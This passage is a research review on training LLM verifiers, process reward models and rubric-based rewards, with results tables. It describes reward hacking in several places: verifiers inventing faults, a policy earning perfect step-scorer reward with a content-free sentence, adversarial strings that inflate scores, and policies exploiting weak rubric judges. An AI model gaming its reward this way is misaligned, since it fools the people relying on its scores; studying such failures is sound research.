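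Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often verifiers reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Experts marked 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics and located the errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of 11 verifiers in July 2026, rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs. When its analysis also had to agree with the experts', the figure fell to 55.8%.

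### A second model that grades the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to close this loophole. Mathematical experts first marked proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list the problems it found in a proof and then give a mark. The reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's mark and *s*′ the verifier's. Because the reward depended only on the marks, the verifier could earn the full reward even if it invented a fault in a proof that was bad for some other reason.

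The experts then marked a sample of the verifier's critiques, judging whether the faults were real and justified the mark. From these judgements, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade critiques. The verifier's new reward was a product:

reward = *R*(format) × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*(meta).

The first factor is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. The last is the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct mark supported only by an invented fault now receives no reward if the meta-verifier detects that the fault is invented.

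The average score of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its marks for the proofs were only as accurate as before. The higher scores may overstate how much the critiques improved, because the meta-verifier that assigned them also supplied the reward.

Kong and colleagues provide a better test of the verdicts because experts had labelled the proofs. Starting from the same model, they used reinforcement learning with two different rewards, one based on the verdict alone and the other on both the verdict and the critique. They measured balanced F1, which combines the shares of valid and invalid proofs that the verifier judges correctly. It rose from 61.5 to 66.4 with the first reward and to 69.0 with the second. With 94 test proofs, the difference between the two rewards is suggestive at best. Adding more expert-marked proofs and repaired, correct ones to the training data raised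 the score to 79.1, so the choice of training proofs apparently mattered more than the choice of reward.

Grading a critique is easier than writing one, for the reason Leike and Christiano gave. Shao and colleagues used this to replace their human markers. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many critiques, and the meta-verifier voted several times on whether each reported fault was real. If enough of the critiques with the lowest mark were confirmed, the proof received that mark. If no critique produced a confirmed fault, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were discarded. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks agreed well with expert opinion.

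The verifier's marks then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. In the setting that used the most computation, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's marks.

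### Imitating a better-informed self

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, May 2026) removed the need for experts to mark critiques. Its method relies on the fact that a model often can't find the flaw in a solution on its own but can when given a correct solution for comparison. For example, a model that reads "33 + 20 = 53" in solution A may miss the error, but the missing "− 6" is much easier to detect with solution B next to it.

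Even when a model has a reference solution, it seems to need to write out its comparison to find an error in another attempt. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (October 2026) reports that a model with a reference solution could locate an error when it wrote a critique. When the model only assigned probabilities to the words of the faulty attempt, they did not reliably mark the error, or even separate right attempts from wrong ones.

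Wu and Raghunathan use one model in two roles. The teacher receives the problem *x*, the attempted solution *y* and the reference solution *y*\*. The student receives only *x* and *y*. Each produces a verdict and some written feedback, and training brings the student's output closer to the teacher's by reducing

loss = E[*D*(*V*(· | *x*, *y*), *V*\*(· | *x*, *y*, *y*\*))] + λ × *L*(verdict).

*V* gives the student's probabilities for every possible response, and *V*\* gives the teacher's. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. E is an average over problems and attempted solutions. The last term is the reinforcement learning loss for the verdict alone, weighted by λ. After training, the student works on new problems without a reference solution.

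Wu and Raghunathan trained the student to copy critiques collected from the teacher and saw no improvement. Their explanation is that copying teaches the student to continue critiques the teacher began. In use, the student has to continue its own critiques, and once it writes something the teacher wouldn't have written, it is in a situation its training never covered.

The method that worked, called on-policy distillation, trains the student on its own writing. Suppose its critique of solution A begins, "Both counts are correct, and the total". The student may then give high probability to words of approval. The teacher is given the reference solution, which includes the subtraction, so it gives higher probability to words about numbers counted twice. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at that point, just before the critique would go wrong.

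Copying fixed critiques worked for Zhang and colleagues, and Wu and Raghunathan don't claim that it always fails. But GenRM's problems were mostly easier, and its critiques only had to produce a good score for choosing among solutions. In Wu and Raghunathan's task, another model had to use the feedback to repair a solution.

### Results in mathematics and science

In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote a solution, and a second copy of the model, acting as verifier, accepted it or sent it back with feedback. This repeated until the verifier accepted a solution or 20 rounds had passed. The problems came from two sets of about 150 competition problems each, "Hard" and "Hardest". Without help, Qwen3-8B solved the "Hard" problems in less than a fifth of its attempts and the "Hardest" in none of 32 attempts.

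With the trained verifier, 27.4% of attempts on the Hard problems ended in a right answer, compared with 20.6% with an untrained one. On the Hardest problems, 5.5% did, about double the untrained verifier's rate. The same method had a much larger effect on science questions, which Wu and Raghunathan sorted by difficulty in the same way. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| System | Hardest science | Hard science |
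|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The comparison with larger models is unfair to them because the small model could revise its answer up to 20 times, while they had no verifier. The comparison between the second and third rows is fair, and it shows that the loop barely improved the science results until the verifier was trained.

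Rewarding the verdict alone helped only marginally in this test. That doesn't contradict Heimdall's results, because Shi and Jin measured the accuracy of verdicts, while Wu and Raghunathan measured whether the solver recovered from its errors. A reward for graded critiques also had little effect, but Wu and Raghunathan had to use GPT-5.2 because they had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they didn't fully test DeepSeek's method.

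Wu and Raghunathan separated the value of the feedback from that of the verdict by replacing the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varying only the text. Feedback from an untrained verifier raised accuracy on the Hard problems by 5.2 points over simply stating that the solution appeared to be incorrect. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. Training also improved the verdicts, since at the same acceptance rate, the solutions the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be right.

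Training also helped smaller verifiers. The 8-billion-parameter solver reached 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, almost as high as with a trained verifier of its own size. With a trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, it reached 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier.

### Training the solver with the verifier's feedback

Wu and Raghunathan then took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the loop. The solver attempted a problem, received the verifier's feedback and tried again, and its reward depended on whether the last answer matched the reference answer. Because the verifier didn't set the reward, the solver couldn't increase its reward by fooling it, unlike the policy in an earlier section that earned rewards with meaningless text.

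The solver's accuracy improved even on its first attempt, before any feedback, rising from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones. The same amount of additional ordinary training gave no improvement. With the verifier present for all 20 rounds, the solver reached 27.3% on the Hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the solver that had only continued ordinary training.

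Only part of the improvement came from the trained verifier. In another run, the solver criticised its own attempts, with no trained verifier and no reference solutions. Averaged over the two sets, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the trained verifier was used. Most of the first-attempt gain therefore came from practice at revising. The verifier's effect was larger after 20 rounds, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

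### Does learning to solve teach a model to check?

If checking a solution mostly means solving the problem again, a model that learns to solve problems should get better at checking without being trained to check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and trained two copies of each with the same reinforcement learning method. They rewarded one copy for solving mathematics problems and the other for judging whether its own answers were right. Both copies then judged a different model's solutions and solved problems from six benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

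| Model size | Checking, before training | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training to solve problems had no effect on the smallest model's checking and made the middle model worse at it. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving doesn't bring better checking. The largest model is an exception, because training it to solve improved its checking almost as much as training it to check did. With only three model sizes, we can't tell whether this is a trend.

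Training models to check answers improved their problem solving more than training them to solve problems improved their checking. Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and used fewer tokens, about a quarter as many for the largest model. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average accuracy for the smallest model (22.7%) and the largest (40.3%).

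A likely reason is that checking answers this way involved solving the problems. Chen and colleagues describe the verifier's input as a question and an answer, and list the reasoning that led to the answer separately. A verifier that receives little or no working has to produce its own derivation, so rewarding it for a correct yes or no would also reward it for solving the problem.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with proofs. It tested whether a 4-billion-parameter model could label every step of a proof correctly. Reinforcement learning on solving problems barely changed the model's accuracy, from 48.2% to 48.3%, while training on checking proofs raised it to 74.7%.

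Among leading models, skill at writing proofs is more closely related to rejecting invalid proofs for good reasons than to judging proofs well overall. Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote proofs with how well they judged other proofs of the same theorems. Proof-writing skill had a rank correlation of 0.21 with balanced F1, but a correlation of 0.78 with the share of invalid proofs rejected for good reasons. GPT-5.5, which wrote the best proofs, was also among the best at rejecting invalid ones. Yet at its highest setting it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs, because it treated ordinary omissions and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Skill at proving theorems seems to help a model find faults, but judging which faults matter is a separate skill.

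### What imitation can pass on

Wu and Raghunathan's student imitates a teacher that has information the student lacks. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of this kind of training, calls the danger an imitation gap, meaning that the student may learn to reproduce behaviour it can't justify from its own inputs. The more the teacher's extra information gives away the solution, the greater the risk that the student memorises instead of learning. *DemoPSD* (2026) states the limit formally. If *y*\* still affects the teacher's next word given the problem and everything written so far, no student without *y*\* can match the teacher exactly, however large it is.

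In checking mathematics, the gap between student and teacher is partly one of effort, because a student that does enough work can find what the teacher finds by comparison. A student could learn to make the criticism "The overlap is missing" by rereading the question, but it can reliably write "The answer should be 1347" only if it has solved the problem.

Some of the trained verifier's feedback seems to imitate the form of an expert's correction without the skill behind it. One solution to a problem about a slow watch put the elapsed time at 140 hours. The verifier wrote that this figure was incorrect and then gave the correct time as 140 hours. In a counting problem, it wrote that the solver had missed cases where "two factors are even (but not both divisible by 2)", which is impossible. It was right to reject both solutions, but neither critique explains the error.

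In one of the better examples, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2020. The solver assumed that the sequence approaches the average of the first 2020 terms. The untrained verifier accepted this assumption, while the trained one identified it as false. The experiment with correct verdicts is stronger evidence than any example, because the trained verifier's feedback helped the solver there when the verdict could not have. So imitation passed on some ability to find errors, though unevenly.

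It is less certain how much of that ability came from the reference solutions. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites an experiment on training solvers in which the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and the gains were nearly as large. Most of the benefit in such cases must have come from something other than the content of the reference. The same swap would be a good test for verifiers, because if a teacher with an irrelevant solution trained them equally well, the explanation based on comparison would be wrong.

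If that account is right, somebody had to solve each training problem before the teacher could find the error in an attempt. The student can check new problems without a solution, but only because solutions were available during training. GenRM's critiques similarly depended on correct solutions, and Heimdall's labels depended on reference answers. This limits the method on open problems, where nobody has a solution to give the teacher.

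Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues get their labels from the Lean proof checker instead. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, and the checker finds the first step that fails. A second model then filters out failures that concern only the formal syntax. This method produced 152,000 labelled steps without human markers or reference proofs. Some labels are wrong because a step can fail in Lean even when its mathematics is sound. On four of five tests, a verifier trained on these labels still beat one trained on human labels.

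## Does splitting the check into steps or criteria make it easier?

Most verifiers learn from one verdict on the whole answer, but the verifier trained on Lean's labels learned from a verdict on every step of a proof. Training on whether each step is right is called process supervision, and training on whether the final answer is right is called outcome supervision. Process supervision is used in the hope that many small judgements are easier than one large one. For example, someone who can't tell whether 47 is correct can still see that zero is not a positive integer. When an answer has no steps and no single correct form, as with medical advice, a list of criteria can divide the check in a similar way.

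### How a step scorer works

Most papers use the term "process reward model" for a verifier that scores individual steps. To build one, developers have to decide where each step ends, who labels the steps, and how to combine the step scores into one.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on a new line. People then labelled each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for example valid but misleading). They stopped at the first negative step, which saved labour and kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. When a solution is wrong, outcome labels and step labels both show that it contains a mistake, but only step labels show where.

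The trained scorer reads a solution once and gives, after each step, the probability *p* that the step is correct. Best-of-N selection needs one score per solution, and there are two common ways to get it:

product = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

minimum = the smallest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ

The product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct, while the minimum is the score of the weakest step. The table shows both for solutions B and C, using invented scores.

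| Step | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3 | "33", score 0.98 | "34", score 0.30 |
| Multiples of 5 | "20", score 0.98 | "20", score 0.98 |
| Multiples of 15 | "6", score 0.95 | "7", score 0.60 |
| Total | "47", score 0.97 | "47", score 0.97 |
| Product | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Both rules rank B far above C. Outcome supervision would label C correct because its final answer is 47. In Lightman and colleagues' version, every token of C, including the false count of 34, would get the same label as the tokens of B.

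Solution A is harder to check step by step because its mistake is a missing step. A scorer can catch the omission only where the solution presents 53 as the answer, even though the arithmetic there is correct.

The product and the minimum can rank solutions differently when the solutions differ in length. A sound solution with 40 steps, each scored 0.98, has a product of 0.45. A four-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.5 and three at 0.98 ranks higher, with a product of 0.47. The minimum reverses the ranking, scoring the first solution 0.98 and the second 0.5, but it can't distinguish a solution with one doubtful step from one with five. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests, where the product led to 78.2% of problems solved and the minimum to 77.6%.

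### The first experiments

Process supervision seemed at first to improve a model's working more than its final answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Annotators compared sampled solutions with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, which produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The paper reports the percentage of final answers that were wrong and the "trace error", the percentage of right answers whose working contained at least one incorrect step. Each system in the table chose among 96 solutions per problem.

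| What the solver learned from | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether final answers were right | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-supervised verifier | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Process-supervised verifier | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Learning from human-written working, which is a form of process supervision, barely changed the number of wrong answers but greatly reduced the trace error. The choice of labels for the verifier made much less difference. The outcome-supervised verifier was trained on final-answer labels, but its scores agreed better with human labels for the steps. Recognising sound steps may be a good way to predict the answer to a grade-school problem, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.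 The trace errors are also imprecise. The 4.4% figure is an average over annotators, and it would be 0.6% if both had to find a mistake or 8.3% if one was enough.

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step-by-step supervision, using harder problems and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They built the solver and both verifiers from GPT-4, and had each verifier choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The verifier trained on step labels picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. On more than 200 questions from exams newer than the model's training data, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

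The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large step scorer in place of human labellers and trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label. Verifiers trained on step labels did best, those trained only on whether the large scorer had accepted every step did worse, and those trained on whether the final answer was right did worst. The difference between the last two comes from solutions like C, which reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Step labels did better than a single label from the same scorer because they mark where the mistake is.

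The small experiments also suggest why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference. Step labels worked better than final-answer labels at every training-set size, but a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 solutions with step labels, while their verifier trained on final-answer labels learned from 96 solutions to each training problem.

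Labelling PRM800K took a lot of human reasoning, even with help. The labellers could see the correct final answer, and for most of the project they received solutions that the current scorer rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. If the reference answer was right, each of these solutions contained a mistake that the scorer had missed. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. The finished scorer also made mistakes. In one counting problem, it accepted a step that counted five ways to exchange a ball when there were ten. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results, left open whether they would hold outside mathematics.

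### Labels from sampled completions

Because human step labels are expensive, developers looked for ways to generate them. The usual method takes a solution up to a given step and has a model finish it many times. The label for the step is

label = completions that reach the reference answer / completions sampled,

or, in a simpler version, 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd, a widely used step scorer, learned from labels of this kind.

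Suppose a model finishes solution C eight times from each step. After the false count of 34 multiples of 3, the model will get 34 + 20 − 6 = 48 if it makes no further mistakes. Perhaps two of the eight completions reach 47, either by correcting the count or by making a second mistake that cancels it, so the step's label is 0.25. The false count of 7 multiples of 15 cancels the first error. Only simple arithmetic remains after it, and all eight completions reach 47, so this step gets a label of 1 although it is wrong.

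The label measures how likely this model is to get the right answer from this point, not whether the step is valid. A valid step can get a low label if it starts an approach that the model can't finish. For example, someone could solve the problem by counting the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and subtracting from 100, but a weak model might always make a mistake on the way. The label would also change if a stronger model wrote the completions, even though the step would be the same.

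Uesato and colleagues draw the same distinction between their two verifiers. The process-supervised one estimates whether the steps so far are right. The outcome-supervised one also scores every step, but it estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Each step is labelled with the result of the solution it came from, which amounts to using a single completion per step. The chance of success is useful for deciding which of several unfinished solutions to continue, but it is a poor measure of whether the steps in a finished solution are sound. Labels from a proof checker don't confuse soundness with the chance of success, but they are available only for steps that a person or program can translate into a formal language.

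### What step scorers respond to

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested one scorer of each kind. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, so the study used its score after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first error, so the study used its lowest step score. The study altered either the solutions or their questions and recorded the average change in score.

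| Change | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unfounded assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording shouldn't affect the score, and it had little effect. A good checker should heavily penalise the second and third changes. The Qwen scorer did so on average, though it gave many solutions with unfounded assumptions the same high score as before. The Skywork scorer was much less sensitive to these changes.

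These results suggest that neither scorer depends much on style. But style mattered more after Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using the step scores as its only reward. With a small Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain.

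With the Qwen scorer, the policy reached a perfect reward within 100 training steps by learning to reply only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because this reply makes no claims, even its weakest step contains no error.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that step scorers detect fluent text and don't verify reasoning, which is too strong for the Qwen scorer, given how sharply it marked down altered numbers. It seems more likely that ordinary solutions rarely contain the wording that fools these scorers, and that training led the policy to use it. The problems were also far too hard for such a small policy to have much chance of raising its reward by solving them. Still, neither a test on fixed solutions nor a direct attack predicted what would happen in training. For the attack, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions.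 On new problems, the best string raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack didn't work at all on the Qwen scorer, which then failed worst in training.

### Consulting step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, also found that step scores can ruin a policy, and proposed limiting when those scores count toward the reward. Their method starts from a weakness of rewards based on final answers, which teach the policy nothing when every attempt at a question fails. Before training, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt at 45.6% of MATH questions.

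VeriGate uses the final-answer check whenever some attempts pass and others fail. It consults the step scorer only when all of them fail. Each step then gets credit for its own score and the scores of the steps that follow it,

*c*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ,

where *r*ⱼ is the score of step *j*. To get the step's advantage, the program subtracts the mean credit over all the steps in all the attempts and divides by the standard deviation. Different parts of one solution can therefore get different advantages, so training can reinforce a good start to a failed attempt.

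The table shows the percentage of problems that the small policy solved after training with different rewards. AMC is a small set of competition problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Final answer, or the product if every attempt fails | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

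Using only the product of step scores more than halved the policy's accuracy on GSM8K. The third row suggests that most of the recovery came from restricting when the scores count, and the more elaborate credit rule added a little. A policy with 7 billion parameters scored 92.0% on GSM8K with the product and 92.3% with final-answer rewards, so the harm depends on the policy as well as the scorer.

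Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if a trick raises every credit for a question by the same amount or the same factor. But a trick usually starts in one attempt, which would then outscore the others, so the proof covers a trick only once every attempt uses it. Their comparison with a second scorer is better evidence that VeriGate resists tricks. On hard problems, a policy trained on the product of the Qwen scorer's step scores scored 0.51 with that scorer and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, while the VeriGate policy scored 0.20 and 0.14. The first policy had evidently learned features that raise only the Qwen scorer's scores.

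Another possible repair is to make the scorer harder to fool. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a scorer against a second model, which tries to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the scorer will accept. This should help the scorer catch the kinds of errors the second model can produce.

### Detecting an error and locating it

Locating an error is useful even when nobody uses step scores as rewards, because a person can go straight to it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions that experts had either confirmed or found to be flawed. They tested whether models could detect which solutions were flawed and identify the flaws. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps in the table matter more than the absolute scores. The first score is F1 and the second is accuracy, so small differences between them mean little.

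| Material | Best model, judging the solution | Best model, identifying the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| University mathematics and science theorems | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for wrong reasons | Not tested | 0.40 |

The last row is the closest to solution C. Recchia and colleagues kept only arguments that correctly stated whether a program worked but misidentified what was wrong with it. With no wrong conclusion to signal an error, the best model found the flaw in only 40% of cases. Human experts found it in 26%, and they often disagreed with one another, so some of these flaws must be hard to identify.

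Having a correct solution for comparison also helped models find the first error in flawed science solutions. OpenAI's o3 found it in 79% of cases when given a correct solution, compared with 69% for the best model working without one. Newer models still have trouble identifying errors in full proofs. Even the best of Kong and colleagues' verifiers rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons.

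### Rubrics for answers without a single reference

A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for an answer as

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Matching a reference answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

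Suppose a rubric for the divisibility problem has four equally weighted criteria: the answer finds 33 multiples of 3, finds 20 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 multiples of 15, and concludes with 47. Solution B scores 1, while solutions A and C each meet two criteria and score 0.5. This improves on checking only the final answer, which can't separate B from C. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes using rubrics in mathematics to penalise spurious steps that a right-or-wrong reward would accept. But the criteria describe one route to the answer, so they penalise any other. A program that loops through the numbers from 1 to 100 and counts 47 would score only 0.25, although its method is sound.

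Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually showing them a reference answer. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one comparison, they trained on medical questions and tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the criteria.

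| What the judge used to give the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric helped the judge even when whoever wrote it had no reference answer, and it helped more when they had one. As with trained verifiers, some of the judge's apparent skill comes from someone having already answered the question.

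In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. Across the experiments, this worked better than judging each criterion separately and adding up the weights. So the benefit came mainly from telling the judge what to look for, and less from splitting the verdict.

### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in these experiments and also graded the final tests, so some of the improvement may reflect what that particular judge accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by separating two ways a rubric reward can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

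To measure the judge's errors, they trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

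With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The medical policy trained with the weaker judge peaked on HealthBench after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its reward was still rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of these wrong credits into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but its errors were split among the three groups in almost the same proportions. In each group, the judge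 accepted an answer that came close to the criterion, so a judge can make these errors even when it has only one small question to answer.

To find faults in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy for 85.8% of medical questions when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model for 78.4% when it couldn't. This policy had been trained with the stronger judge, so better judging didn't prevent this disagreement. On a seven-point scale, the policy's answers had become more complete (by 1.07 points) but less factually correct (by 0.85) and much less concise (by 2.91).

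The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being accurate or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence is a correlation, and the judges that worked without a rubric were also models, but all three judges agreed on the direction of the change.

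### Judging long records of an agent's work

The criteria in these studies applied to single answers. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools, the evidence about one criterion may be scattered across its output. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) paired 2,458 criteria with research reports averaging 7,100 tokens or records of coding work averaging 49,400. People labelled whether each output met its criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of the reports, scoring 94.7, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of the coding records, scoring 89.4. Guessing would score 50. Individual human annotators scored 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best models were about as reliable as people.

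The judges' mistakes were mainly of two types. In partial satisfaction, the judge treats some of the evidence as enough. For instance, one criterion required an assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to hand over a secret key but revealed that a hidden rule prevented it. A judge passed this because the assistant had kept the key secret. In requirement expansion, the judge adds conditions that aren't in the criterion. GPT-5.4 often did this with coding records, treating optional conditions as compulsory.

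Splitting clearly helped here. When Peng and colleagues asked about four or five criteria at once, every judge they tested became less accurate on the coding records, often by more than 10 points. Gunjal and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because they compared rewards for fairly short answers, while these judges had to search a long record for separate pieces of evidence. The quality of the criteria also matters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, compound criteria were the largest source of wrong credits. Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, so judges will probably do worse on rubrics that nobody has cleaned up.

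### Whether the small errors cancel

Three of the best judges in Peng and colleagues' tests rarely made the same mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. This suggests a panel of different models could correct many of the errors that individual models make.

But Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges carry only about as much information as two independent votes. The two findings are compatible because the measured overlaps, though low, are three or four times what chance would produce. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, judges with these error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7% if they erred independently. The wording of a rubric is one possible cause of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes five judges that all gave the top mark for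 coherence to several answers that human raters had placed one level lower, and suggests that judges and raters may have read the absolute wording of the top level differently.

Shared errors also limit what longer rubrics can achieve. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that the chance of a wrong overall verdict is at most

exp(−Δ² / 2*V*),

where Δ is the average margin by which the weighted criteria favour the right verdict and *V* is the variance of their total. In the simplest case, there are *m* equally weighted criteria, each with an average margin μ and a standard deviation σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Then Δ = *m*μ and *V* = *m*σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Take μ to be half of σ. With 20 uncorrelated criteria, the bound is 8%. With a correlation of 0.2 it is 59%, and no number of criteria can bring it below 54%. Adding a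 criterion that fails whenever the existing ones fail gives almost no protection.

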